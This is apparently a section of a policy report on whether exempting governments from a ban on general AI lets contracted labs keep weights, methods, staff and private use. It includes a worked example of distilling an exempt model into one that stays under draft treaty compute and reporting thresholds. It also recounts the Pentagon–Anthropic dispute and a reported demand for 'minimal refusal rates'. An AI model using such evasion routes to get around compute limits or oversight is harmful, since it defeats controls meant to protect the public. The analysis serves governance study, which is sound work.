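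A ban on private development of general AI would make it easier for the government to recruit researchers. A researcher who wants to build general AI can now choose among several rich companies. If only the state could lawfully do that work, the researchers who cared most about it would have one possible employer, and the labs would have fewer reasons to keep paying them. The government could then hire the labs' staff without taking over the labs. Many researchers would refuse on principle to build general AI for an army, as some Google employees refused to do much milder work on Project Maven in 2018. But a program might need only a few hundred who were willing.

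A lab already has its own software and a team that has trained several models together and knows how to run the lab's cluster. A new government program would need at least a year to assemble something similar, and probably longer with security clearances. An official who wanted the exemption because of a race with China would find it hard to justify that delay. So the second premise is probably true of the United States in the early years of a ban, though no contract signed so far establishes it. It is less certain for later years, or for a government willing to wait.

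Even El Capitan is not entirely a government effort, because a contractor runs Lawrence Livermore and employs its scientists, as at most national laboratories. Unlike a frontier lab, the contractor has no chatbot to improve or sell to commercial customers. If its scientists trained general AI, they would learn as much as OpenAI's would, but they would have to change employers to sell what they learned.

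## What the company keeps when the contract ends

Besides its fee, a company that trained general AI for a government might keep the weights, the training data and methods, the data center it built for the job, and staff who could do the job again. While the model ran on the company's own machines, the company could also use it in its own business. The third premise of the loophole argument is that something the company keeps stays useful outside the contract. In the United States, ownership rules mostly favor the company.

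### Who owns software that the Pentagon paid for

The Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, known as DFARS, has a standard clause for software that companies don't offer to the public, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025). The clause does not make the government the owner. It gives the government a license, and the breadth of the license depends mainly on who paid for development:

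- If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights. It may use the software for any purpose and let anyone else do the same.
- If the government and the company both paid, the government gets government-purpose rights. It may use the software freely itself and pass it to other contractors for government work, but it may not use it commercially. After five years, or another period that the parties agree, these become unlimited rights.
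- If the company paid for everything, the government gets restricted rights. Unless the contract says otherwise, it may run the program on only one computer at a time, and it may show the program to few outsiders.

The company keeps every right that it doesn't grant. All three licenses are nonexclusive and limit only what the government may do, so a company can still use and sell software that the government paid for in full.

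The Pentagon wants companies to use this freedom. Its instructions to contracting officers, in DFARS's *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights*, recommend a longer period of government-purpose rights when five years would not give the company enough time to commercialize the software. This policy is sensible for radar software but is the wrong default for a model that a ban was meant to keep out of private hands, and an agency would have to negotiate different terms.

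The funding rule would especially benefit a lab that trained a banned model without a government contract, hoping to sell it later. Such a lab would have the weakest claim to the exemption, but because it paid for all the training itself, it could keep the strongest rights to the model and grant the government only restricted rights on delivery.

It is unclear whether the clause covers weights. DFARS defines a program as a set of instructions that can cause a computer to do something, and it excludes databases from its definition of software. A file of weights is a long list of numbers, so it looks like data, but the model can't do anything without it. If weights are data, a separate clause on technical data might apply instead.

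The funding test is also hard to apply to models, because officials are supposed to ask who paid for each separable part of the software, down to a single subroutine. If a lab fine-tunes its commercial model with Pentagon money, the training may change every weight slightly, and nobody can separate the privately funded part from the rest. Any license is of little use if the contract only gives the government answers over a network, since the government would then have rights in a model it couldn't copy.

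None of this affects the labs much today, because the Pentagon mostly buys access to their models as commercial software. For such software, DFARS requires officials to accept the license that the company normally gives the public, if it is legal and meets the users' needs. The government gets only the rights in that license unless the company agrees to more. Under a ban, most general AI would not count as commercial software, because the category covers software that companies have offered to the public or soon will. A model that a lab had sold before the ban took effect might still qualify.

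### Agreements with negotiable ownership

Neither set of rules covers the labs' 2025 agreements, because they are other transaction agreements. DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2026), training slides from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lists DFARS among the rules that don't apply to them. The Bayh-Dole Act, the usual law on patents from federally funded research, doesn't apply either. Slides from the Association of Corporate Counsel (2019), a body for in-house lawyers, also list the statute on technical data, but note that an earlier Pentagon guide suggested following the ordinary rules anyway. The statute that authorizes prototype agreements, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, doesn't settle who owns the result. According to The Government Contractor, a legal periodical, the Pentagon calls most of the terms "fully negotiable".

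An agency could use this freedom to demand the weights and forbid all private use, but DARPA tells Pentagon negotiators that intellectual property terms in a prototype agreement should focus on what is necessary to operate and maintain the prototype. An agency could meet that standard without restricting the company at all, because it could run a model for years with a copy and a license. In research agreements, the company's rights depend on its share of the costs and its need to commercialize the technology. Kelly (2019) calls other transaction agreements "catnip for technology companies", partly because a company can protect what it already owns and benefit from what it develops under the agreement.

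Under a ban, the state would be the only lawful customer for general AI, which would strengthen its bargaining position, but only a few labs could do the work. The statute also favors whichever lab gets the first agreement. If the agency held a competition for the prototype and the lab completed the prototype, the agency may award the follow-on production contract without another competition. Above $100 million, a senior official must first find in writing that this is essential to "critical national security objectives" and notify Congress. An official who believed the country was in a race for general AI could easily make that finding. So the agency's best chance to bargain over the weights would come before the first award, when it still had several bidders.

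The U.S. Code also allows an agreement under which the agency hands the prototype to another contractor. If the agency gave a model to Palantir to build into its software, two private companies might have the weights.

However, owning a model doesn't make it lawful to use. DARPA reminds its staff that laws binding everyone who does business in the United States still apply to these agreements, and a ban on general AI would presumably be such a law. If the exemption covered only military purposes, a lab could own the weights and still commit a crime by running them for its own purposes. If the exemption were broader, the ordinary ownership rules would not stop the lab from doing so.

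### What the released agreements show

According to The Intercept, the four labs agreed in 2025 to build prototype AI tools for the military. Its report on the released pages doesn't describe any term on who owns the model weights. The labs almost certainly own their commercial models, which they trained with private money. Ownership of the versions they have refined for the Pentagon is less clear.

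The government withheld text that may show what the company keeps. It blacked out the descriptions of deliverables added after the original signing, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, and withheld all of a section called "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. The deliverables matter because a contractor usually has to hand over only what the agreement lists. A lab that promises a tool for summarizing intelligence reports may be able to deliver the tool and keep the model it runs on.

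The plan to train models on classified records raises the same question. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, but doesn't cover who would own the resulting weights. If the ordinary rules applied, a private model trained with public funds would probably count as mixed funding, so the company would remain the owner. Under an other transaction agreement, the owner would be whoever the parties had named.

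Secrecy may matter more than ownership in that case. Weights trained on classified reports could reveal the reports' contents, so the government could keep the weights in its own facility even if the company owned them. That argument is weaker for a general model trained mostly on public text. The government would have to classify such a model based on its capabilities, and could probably justify doing so for general AI.

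### A distillation that stays under the cap

A company that can't take the weights may still be able to copy some of the model's ability. Suppose a ban applied MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations to everyone except the state, and a lab lawfully trained a model for the state with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The lab now wants a better commercial model that stays within the limit.

Engineers estimate that training a model takes 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction and another four while the training software works out how to correct the model.

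The lab first trains a model with 10<sup>11</sup> parameters on 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> tokens of ordinary text, which takes 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>, or 9.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, operations. Then it has the exempt model write 10<sup>10</sup> tokens of worked solutions, computer code and explanations, about as much text as tens of thousands of books. Training the smaller model on this text takes another 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The total is 9.66 × 10<sup>23</sup>, about 3 percent below the limit and less than a five-hundredth of the operations used to train the exempt model. Generating the solutions, code and explanations probably wouldn't count toward the limit, because MIRI's draft measures only computation that adjusts a model's weights.

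The draft by Scher and colleagues would cover part of this. The first run is far above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve it in advance, and the lab would have to disclose its code and training data. But the second run is below 10<sup>22</sup>, so the lab wouldn't need to report it if it counts as a separate run. It is also well below the draft's stricter limit of 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of a finished model. The articles that define and limit training have no rule for adding successive runs together, so the lab could perhaps repeat the step with fresh text.

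The lab might not even need a monitored data center for the second run. The draft allows up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside declared facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations. At that speed, the second run would take four to five days, although the lab's engineers would have some difficulty fitting such a large model's training into the chips' memory.

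The draft's articles on training and research don't mention distillation. The closest rule restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute limits. Companies were already using distillation to make models cheaper to run, so a lab could plausibly deny that its purpose was to evade the limits. The gap is understandable, because MIRI's draft exempts no state. The coalition's technical body may authorize runs above the limit for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, but it would be unlikely to approve a general model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A legislature that borrowed the limits and added an exemption would create the problem, and would need its own rule on what companies may do with an exempt model's outputs.

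The arithmetic doesn't show how good the smaller model would be. The exempt model's text makes up less than one percent of its training data, and it probably couldn't learn everything that a much larger model can do. The smaller model would improve most on the kinds of task that the lab chose for the examples. If it matched people at most intellectual work, a ban based on ability could forbid it however little computing it took. More likely, the model itself would be legal and better than anything competitors could build under the same limit. Whether the lab made it legally would depend on the exemption. The EU's wording would prohibit using the military model for this purpose, but a looser contract exemption might allow it.

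### Methods and the people who know them

A new training method could be worth more to a lab than the model's outputs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If exempt work produced another improvement of that size, a lab that kept the method after the contract ended could use 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a model that would take its competitors more than 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Competitors would face prison for attempting a training run that large.

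DFARS counts algorithms, processes and formulas as software, so under the ordinary rules the government would get a license to a written method and the company would keep the other rights. The company would also keep training examples it wrote or collected for the project, though the government would presumably keep its own records.

MIRI's draft would make it hard to use a new method in private. Above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar technique as evidence of forbidden research. The developer would have to limit the method to smaller runs or reveal it to the coalition and ask for approval. A ban that limited only the amount of computing would not create this barrier.

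What engineers remember is harder to control, because ownership clauses cover what has been written down. An engineer who has watched a huge training run fail knows which settings caused the failure, and she will avoid them in her next job without copying a file. Companies that had worked on naval reactors used the same kind of experience to build civilian power plants.

Few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical research staff. They also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous computing budget to develop a frontier model. One exempt program could employ a large share of that group and give them experience that nobody outside could lawfully get.

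The company doesn't own this experience, however, and its engineers can leave for a competitor, so the know-how is worth less to the company than the weights would be. For people who share MIRI's fears, the engineers' freedom to leave makes matters worse, since the knowledge could spread to several companies.

### The data center

A lab might build a large data center for the exempt program and still own it afterwards. According to DARPA, equipment in research agreements can go to the company if it paid the larger share of the costs. In prototype agreements, negotiators are supposed to focus on the equipment the government needs to operate and maintain the prototype. MIRI's draft also lets companies keep their chips, under monitoring.

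Spare chips are the least worrying thing for a company to keep. Once someone erases the exempt model, the chips contain nothing of it, and the ban would still forbid the company to train another. The company could use the chips to run lawful models more cheaply or to bid for the next government program. But it could also start training quickly if the ban lapsed or the government stopped enforcing it. Scher and colleagues have a similar worry that countries could break the agreement faster if they already had the chips.

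### Using the model inside the company

If the company runs the exempt model in its own data center, it could use the model for its own business before the contract ends. The model could write code for the company's other products, help engineers design cheaper data centers, and help executives plan acquisitions. The company could do all this without selling the model or copying its weights.

A ban based on training limits would probably miss all of this. MIRI's draft mainly aims to prevent the training of dangerous models, and it lets people keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors can check whether someone is training a new model much more easily than they can check how someone is using an existing one. They write that if a dangerous model already existed, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. An exempt program would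 create such a model and might leave it on a company's premises.

Private use would also help the company exploit the other things it kept. Employees could use the model to generate text for distillation and explanations of the methods that worked best. For a lab that already sells AI, this might be worth more than the right to sell the exempt model, since it could improve all the lab's lawful products.

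### The fee and the permission

Each of the labs' 2025 agreements is worth at most $200 million over two years. A large lab's private use of general AI could be worth more than that even if it improved the lab's business only slightly. If a lab had revenue of $20 billion a year, a one percent rise would bring in another $200 million every year.

The comparison is rough because revenue isn't profit and the 2025 agreements pay for adapting models that already exist. An agency that commissioned general AI would have to pay for training it, which could cost billions of dollars. But much of that money would go to chips and electricity. A lab that could also use the model privately would still probably gain more from the permission to train it than from the fee.

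If the contract ruled out every private use, the lab would gain little from the permission beyond the fee and what its staff learned, and its profit would have to come from the fee. So an agency should be suspicious of a lab that offers to build general AI for less than it costs. The lab might be patriotic or want to keep the agency as a customer, but it might also expect to make its money elsewhere.

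### Walls, clearances and a ban on sale

Defenders of an exemption can fairly point out that governments have long experience of keeping secret work separate from a contractor's other business. They can add that cleared staff may not talk about what they learned, and that a company forbidden to sell general AI would have little to gain from it. These are good replies to parts of the argument:

| What the company could keep | Walled-off state facility | Security clearances | Ban on private sale |
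|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Closed | Open | Only resale closed |
| Training data and methods | Closed for files, open for ideas | Closed only for disclosure of classified material | Mostly open |
| Computing capacity | Closed if the state owns the chips | Open | Open |
| Staff knowledge | Open | Narrowed | Open |
| Use inside the company | Closed | Open if the contract allows it | Open |

The strongest reply is that the work can be isolated. If the engineers train the model in a government facility, on machines with no outside connection, the company can't copy the weights, run the model for its own business or collect text for distillation. The classified-training plan suggests that the Pentagon thinks this is practical, at least for fine-tuning. But the model has to stay isolated after training. If the agency later put it on an unclassified office network that the company operated, the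 company might regain that access.

Staff who hold a security clearance accept a lifelong duty to protect classified information and can go to prison for revealing it, which will deter most of them from describing a secret training method to a commercial colleague. A clearance does much less to stop an engineer from using the method herself if the company moves her from the military team to the commercial one. She can make better decisions without telling anybody why, and a manager may not notice that she is using anything secret. The company could keep the two teams permanently apart, but its main business would lose some of its best people, and many would refuse to join the military team.

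The argument about sales is the weakest reply in the case of a frontier lab. A ban on selling general AI would remove the most obvious way to make money from it, which might deter a company with no other AI products. But a lab that sells lawful models could still use general AI to improve them. An integrator such as Palantir is in between, since it would have less use for the training methods but could distill its own model and stop paying the labs for theirs.

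Even if a government adopted all three measures, the engineers would leave the program knowing how to build general AI. They could lawfully use that knowledge to build a private system just short of general AI, unless the ban also covered research, as MIRI's draft does.

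## Whether the state can supervise its supplier

A government that hired a lab to build general AI could forbid the lab to use the system privately and then check that it obeyed. The fourth premise of the loophole argument is that such supervision would fail. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, in which the Pentagon expelled Anthropic as a supplier after the company defied it, does not test this premise. They were fighting over what the Pentagon could do with Anthropic's model, whereas the premise is about what a company does with a model it built for the state.

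A customer's right to use a system is separate from its control over what the supplier develops. An army could have the right to use a model for any purpose without knowing that the lab was distilling it into a commercial product. It could also have inspectors at every training run under a contract that barred it from using the model to choose targets. Only control over development bears directly on the fourth premise.

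### The dispute over two limits

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, in some cases through Palantir's software. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Anthropic's terms allowed military customers to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon saw no security risk in them and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

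The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for office AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, which left its negotiators little room to compromise.

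Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, explained his refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. A promise to obey the law didn't satisfy him because "all lawful uses" would include any surveillance the law didn't yet forbid. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

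The Pentagon's case was about who should decide how the armed forces fight. Officials argued that the law already set the limits, and that a supplier who added its own was claiming a veto over military operations. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits, and a commander under attack can't wait for that. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Both this argument and Amodei's are serious, but neither concerns what Anthropic might train next.

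Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred the military's contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying he thought they were "very close".

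### One designation struck down, one upheld

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. The statute at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description, because it had stated its terms openly and the Pentagon had no evidence that it planned to sabotage anything. She also found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, but it could not impose the wider penalties, such as the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

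The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the challenge to the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act and in April declined to suspend the designation. The judges were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That conflict was the war with Iran, which had begun within days of the dispute.

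On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. The majority concluded that the supplier's motive didn't matter. In its later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic described the majority as holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the act required malicious intent.

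The two courts also saw the facts differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two incidents. In one, Claude refused requests from an agency's researchers, and in the other, Anthropic objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had examined what appear to be the same incidents. In the first, she found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and that Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. In the second, she found only that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude, and that Amodei then told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Lin's account is more detailed, but the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's fear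 was reasonable, and judges seldom overrule such judgments in wartime.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the decision, arguing that it puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer 2026) notes that such petitions usually fail but gives this one a better chance than most. Until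 the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures.

### Punishing and replacing a supplier

The Pentagon showed that it could hurt a supplier and do without it, which counts against the fourth premise. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved from Claude to other models, and that the work on Palantir's Maven had moved months earlier. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A lab tempted to misuse a government model would have to consider losses on that scale.

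But the Pentagon depended on the company it was punishing. Michael said the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". That reliance gave Anthropic leverage, and Hegseth's threat to compel the company to keep working makes sense only if he could not easily do without it. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that American commanders used Claude to identify targets in Iran even after Hegseth had banned it. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's Mythos model.

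Anthropic also survived its punishment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of an account of a CNBC interview, the company went public on November 19, valued at almost $2 trillion. Michael said on CNBC the next day that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". The courts had blocked the harshest measures by then, so the share price is weak evidence of what a full boycott would have done, but a company with millions of other customers can survive losing the Pentagon's business.

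Expulsion would be a much heavier penalty under a ban on general AI. A lab that lost its contract would presumably lose its exemption too, and continuing to run the model would then be a crime. Expulsion would also harm the state more, because the state would lose access to general AI unless it had a copy of the weights or another exempt supplier. Michael's solution was to buy from several companies. That would give the state more leverage in a dispute, but each extra supplier would be another private company that knew how to build the banned system.

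The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the threat of expulsion easier to carry out. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that agencies could now use the act against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. The act also covers the risk that someone will "extract data", so the Pentagon might be able to use it against a lab that collected a military model's outputs for distillation. However, the power the court upheld only lets the government exclude a supplier. Officials would need some other authority to enter a lab, inspect its training runs or make it erase a model, and they would first have to discover that the lab had copied something.

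### The refusal clause and the redacted section

The Pentagon also sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", according to a document that The Intercept obtained through its freedom-of-information lawsuit. A model refuses requests largely because its developer trained it to, so OpenAI would probably have had to retrain the model, loosen the filters around it, or both.

OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document was an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the pages it received is labeled a draft. The disputed document is version "P00003" of the contract, and a separate paper that OpenAI and the government both signed on February 6 indicates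 that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with that number.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so readers have some reason for caution, but the document and the retracted confirmation both came from the government. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the complete signed agreement.

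Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause. It is the closest thing in the released papers to a state telling a lab how a model should turn out, and it shows that the Pentagon was willing to ask for that. But the clause would have covered only the military version, so OpenAI could have fully complied and still trained whatever it liked for its other customers.

The "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's amendment of February 27 is fully redacted. It could give the Pentagon a right to inspect OpenAI's work, but it could equally describe how OpenAI monitors the Pentagon's use of the model, since OpenAI says that it runs the filters around the model. Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement also rules out using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If these descriptions are accurate, the Pentagon replaced a supplier that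 could not see or alter its installed models with one that keeps running part of the system.

The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers released so far for Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that those companies escaped oversight, because OpenAI's oversight section appeared in an agreement on classified networks, and in September the reporters were still waiting for Google's and xAI's agreements of that kind.

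### Testing a model without supervising its training

The Pentagon supervises the finished models it installs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the process for Claude. Before a new model goes into service, the Pentagon and the companies that run its cloud systems test the model's security. They also give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic doesn't conduct or oversee these tests. Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or read what officials type into it, and the Pentagon decides when to replace it.

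The state therefore has nearly complete control over its own copy of Claude, and the limits on surveillance and weapons were promises that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. The Intercept reported that Amodei, when asked whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, said he didn't know. But Anthropic still has the original model and everything it learned from training it, and controlling an installed copy doesn't let the Pentagon see what happens at the lab.

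The government's lawyers made a similar point in court, although for a different purpose. They first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no such access, they dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. Lin was unconvinced, partly because the Pentagon had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such sabotage. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of the argument, concluding that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never altered the model again.

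If the government is right, it knows so little about how a lab trains its models that it could miss deliberate changes to one it had bought. It was trying to win a lawsuit, so it may have exaggerated. But even if its tests would catch every such change, they would not detect a lab's private use of the model. Suppose a lab trained general AI for the army, delivered an exact copy and then used the original to write training data for a commercial model. The army's copy would be unchanged and would pass every test.

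None of the released agreements is known to let the Pentagon approve a lab's training runs, read its training logs or restrict what it builds next. This may be because no ban is in force, the labs own their commercial models, and the Pentagon has had little reason to care what else they train. A government that had exempted a company from a ban would have much more reason to care. The Pentagon also has some experience supervising suppliers, since it already keeps inspectors in factories that make its aircraft and missiles. As far as anyone can tell, the state hasn't supervised AI development through these contracts, but it remains unclear whether it could.

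"All lawful purposes" terms don't help, because they only stop the supplier from restricting the customer's lawful uses. If an agency copied such a term into a contract for general AI and added nothing else, it could use the model for anything legal, but the contract wouldn't limit what the company did with the model. Whether the company's private use was legal would depend on the exemption and the rest of the law. The agency would have the term it sought in its dispute with Anthropic, but no protection against the loophole.

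### Who can audit a classified contract

Some auditors can examine contracts that are kept secret from the public. The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct in the department, has staff with security clearances and can subpoena a company's records. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry that involves intelligence, operational plans or certain other sensitive matters, but must give Congress his reasons. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

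The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress, which makes it harder for the Pentagon to control, and it has staff with security clearances. The statute on prototype agreements generally requires any agreement worth more than $5 million to let the office examine the company's records for up to three years after the final payment. A senior contracting official can waive this requirement, and it doesn't apply to some companies that have no other government work open to audit. The office has also had long-running disputes with intelligence agencies over access to their programs.

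Congressional committees can summon officials, demand briefings and cut off money. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, and the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies. For a few of the most secret programs, the defense secretary may brief only the chair and the senior minority member of each responsible committee. Those members usually can't discuss what they learn with colleagues or outside experts, so they might have to judge a lab's account of how it trained its system without technical help.

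The Anthropic case shows how little Congress may learn even when a statute requires the Pentagon to inform it. Before designating a supplier under the law at issue in California, the secretary must explain to the relevant committees which milder measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Lin found that Hegseth had sent six identical notices without this explanation. She noted that Congress had not asked for more information. A routine amendment to a secret training contract would attract much less attention than this prominent dispute with a famous company.

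Even a diligent auditor mostly checks whether a company kept its agreement and charged the right price. If a contract allows private use of a model, or doesn't mention it, the company can pass the audit while doing what the ban's drafters wanted to prevent. The auditor could tell Congress that the terms were unwise but would have no violation to report. If the contract did forbid private use, the auditor would need access to the lab's commercial projects as well as its military one, because the evidence of copying would be in the commercial model.

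Outsiders see far less. The lab agreements are redacted, so the public doesn't know what OpenAI's additional deliverables are or who oversees them. A civilian regulator enforcing a ban would have a similar problem if its inspectors lacked clearances. They might see from electricity use that a lab's data center was training a very large model, but if the lab said the run was classified, they couldn't tell whether it was for the army or for the lab's own next product.

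Much of what the public knows about the Anthropic dispute came out because the company sued. The government filed its entire record of the designation on the court's public docket, including the emails between Michael and Amodei. A lab and an agency both content with a contract allowing private use would have no reason to sue each other, and the terms could stay secret as long as the arrangement suited them.

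## How other bans deal with private suppliers to the state

No government is publicly known to have hired a company to build an AI system that the company could not lawfully build for itself. But governments have long hired companies to make or handle other banned items, including machine guns, nerve agents and nuclear bomb material. How much those suppliers gained for themselves from this work depended a good deal on whether there were other buyers.

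### Machine guns for official buyers

Since May 1986, section 922(o) of title 18 of the US Code has made it a crime for "any person to transfer or possess a machinegun". People may keep and sell machine guns that were lawfully possessed before then. The ban also exempts transfers to or by the federal government, a state or their agencies, and possession "by or under the authority of" any of them, according to the statutory text in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Kittson* (2025).

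The statute doesn't mention manufacturers, so it leaves unclear whether a company may make a machine gun before the army takes delivery. The Ninth Circuit quotes Senator Orrin Hatch as saying in the floor debate that manufacturers' sales to the military "would clearly take place under the authority of the United States". The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) then issued a regulation that lets licensed manufacturers make new machine guns. They can register and transfer them only for "the official use of Federal, State or local governmental entities", according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. They may also make guns for export.

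This regulation requires a manufacturer to have a license but not an order, so it can make guns first and look for a police force to buy them later, much as a lab would in the speculative case. This is tolerable for guns because a company can do little with unsold stock except store it, whereas a lab that trained general AI in the hope of a sale could start using the model the day it finished training.

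The regulation also lets licensed dealers hold a machine gun as a sales sample to show police departments that might buy some. To get one, the dealer sends ATF a "law letter" in which an official, typically a police chief, expresses interest in a demonstration. A chief can write a similar letter to buy guns for the department. In practice, anyone who can sign for a police force can help a private dealer obtain a gun that almost nobody else may have.

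Courts have mostly read the exemption narrowly. Daniel Kittson arranged the sale of a Russian machine gun to an undercover federal agent, then argued that this was a "transfer to" the United States. Two of the three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel rejected his argument, holding that the exemption covers only transfers that the government has authorized for its own benefit. Judge Lawrence VanDyke dissented because the text exempts transfers to the United States without that condition. If a ban on general AI copied the exemption's wording and a court agreed with VanDyke, a lab could claim that selling an unrequested model to the Pentagon was lawful. It would still have to justify possessing the model before the sale.

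Hatch also thought the permission should end with the job. He said that if a police force let an officer buy a machine gun, the officer's authority would lapse when he left, and the force would have to make sure the gun went to another authorized holder. That is easy to arrange for an object the officer can hand back.

### False letters from police chiefs

Brad Wendt already owned two gun stores in Iowa when he became police chief of Adair in July 2018. The town has fewer than 800 residents, and Wendt was one of its two full-time officers. According to the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Wendt* (2026), he wrote his first law letter 17 days after taking office, and within four years he had requested 90 machine guns for purchase or demonstration. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa, says in *Adair Police Chief Sentenced to 60 Months in Federal Prison* that he wrote nearly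 40 letters.

Wendt bought some of the guns with his own money, registered them to the police department and resold them. He paid $2,080 each for a batch of Heckler & Koch MP7A2s and sold two of them for $25,000 each. He made a profit of $79,660 on guns registered to the department. He also used demonstration letters to stock his own store and to help two other dealers. He mounted one of the guns, a .50-caliber weapon, on his personal armored Humvee.

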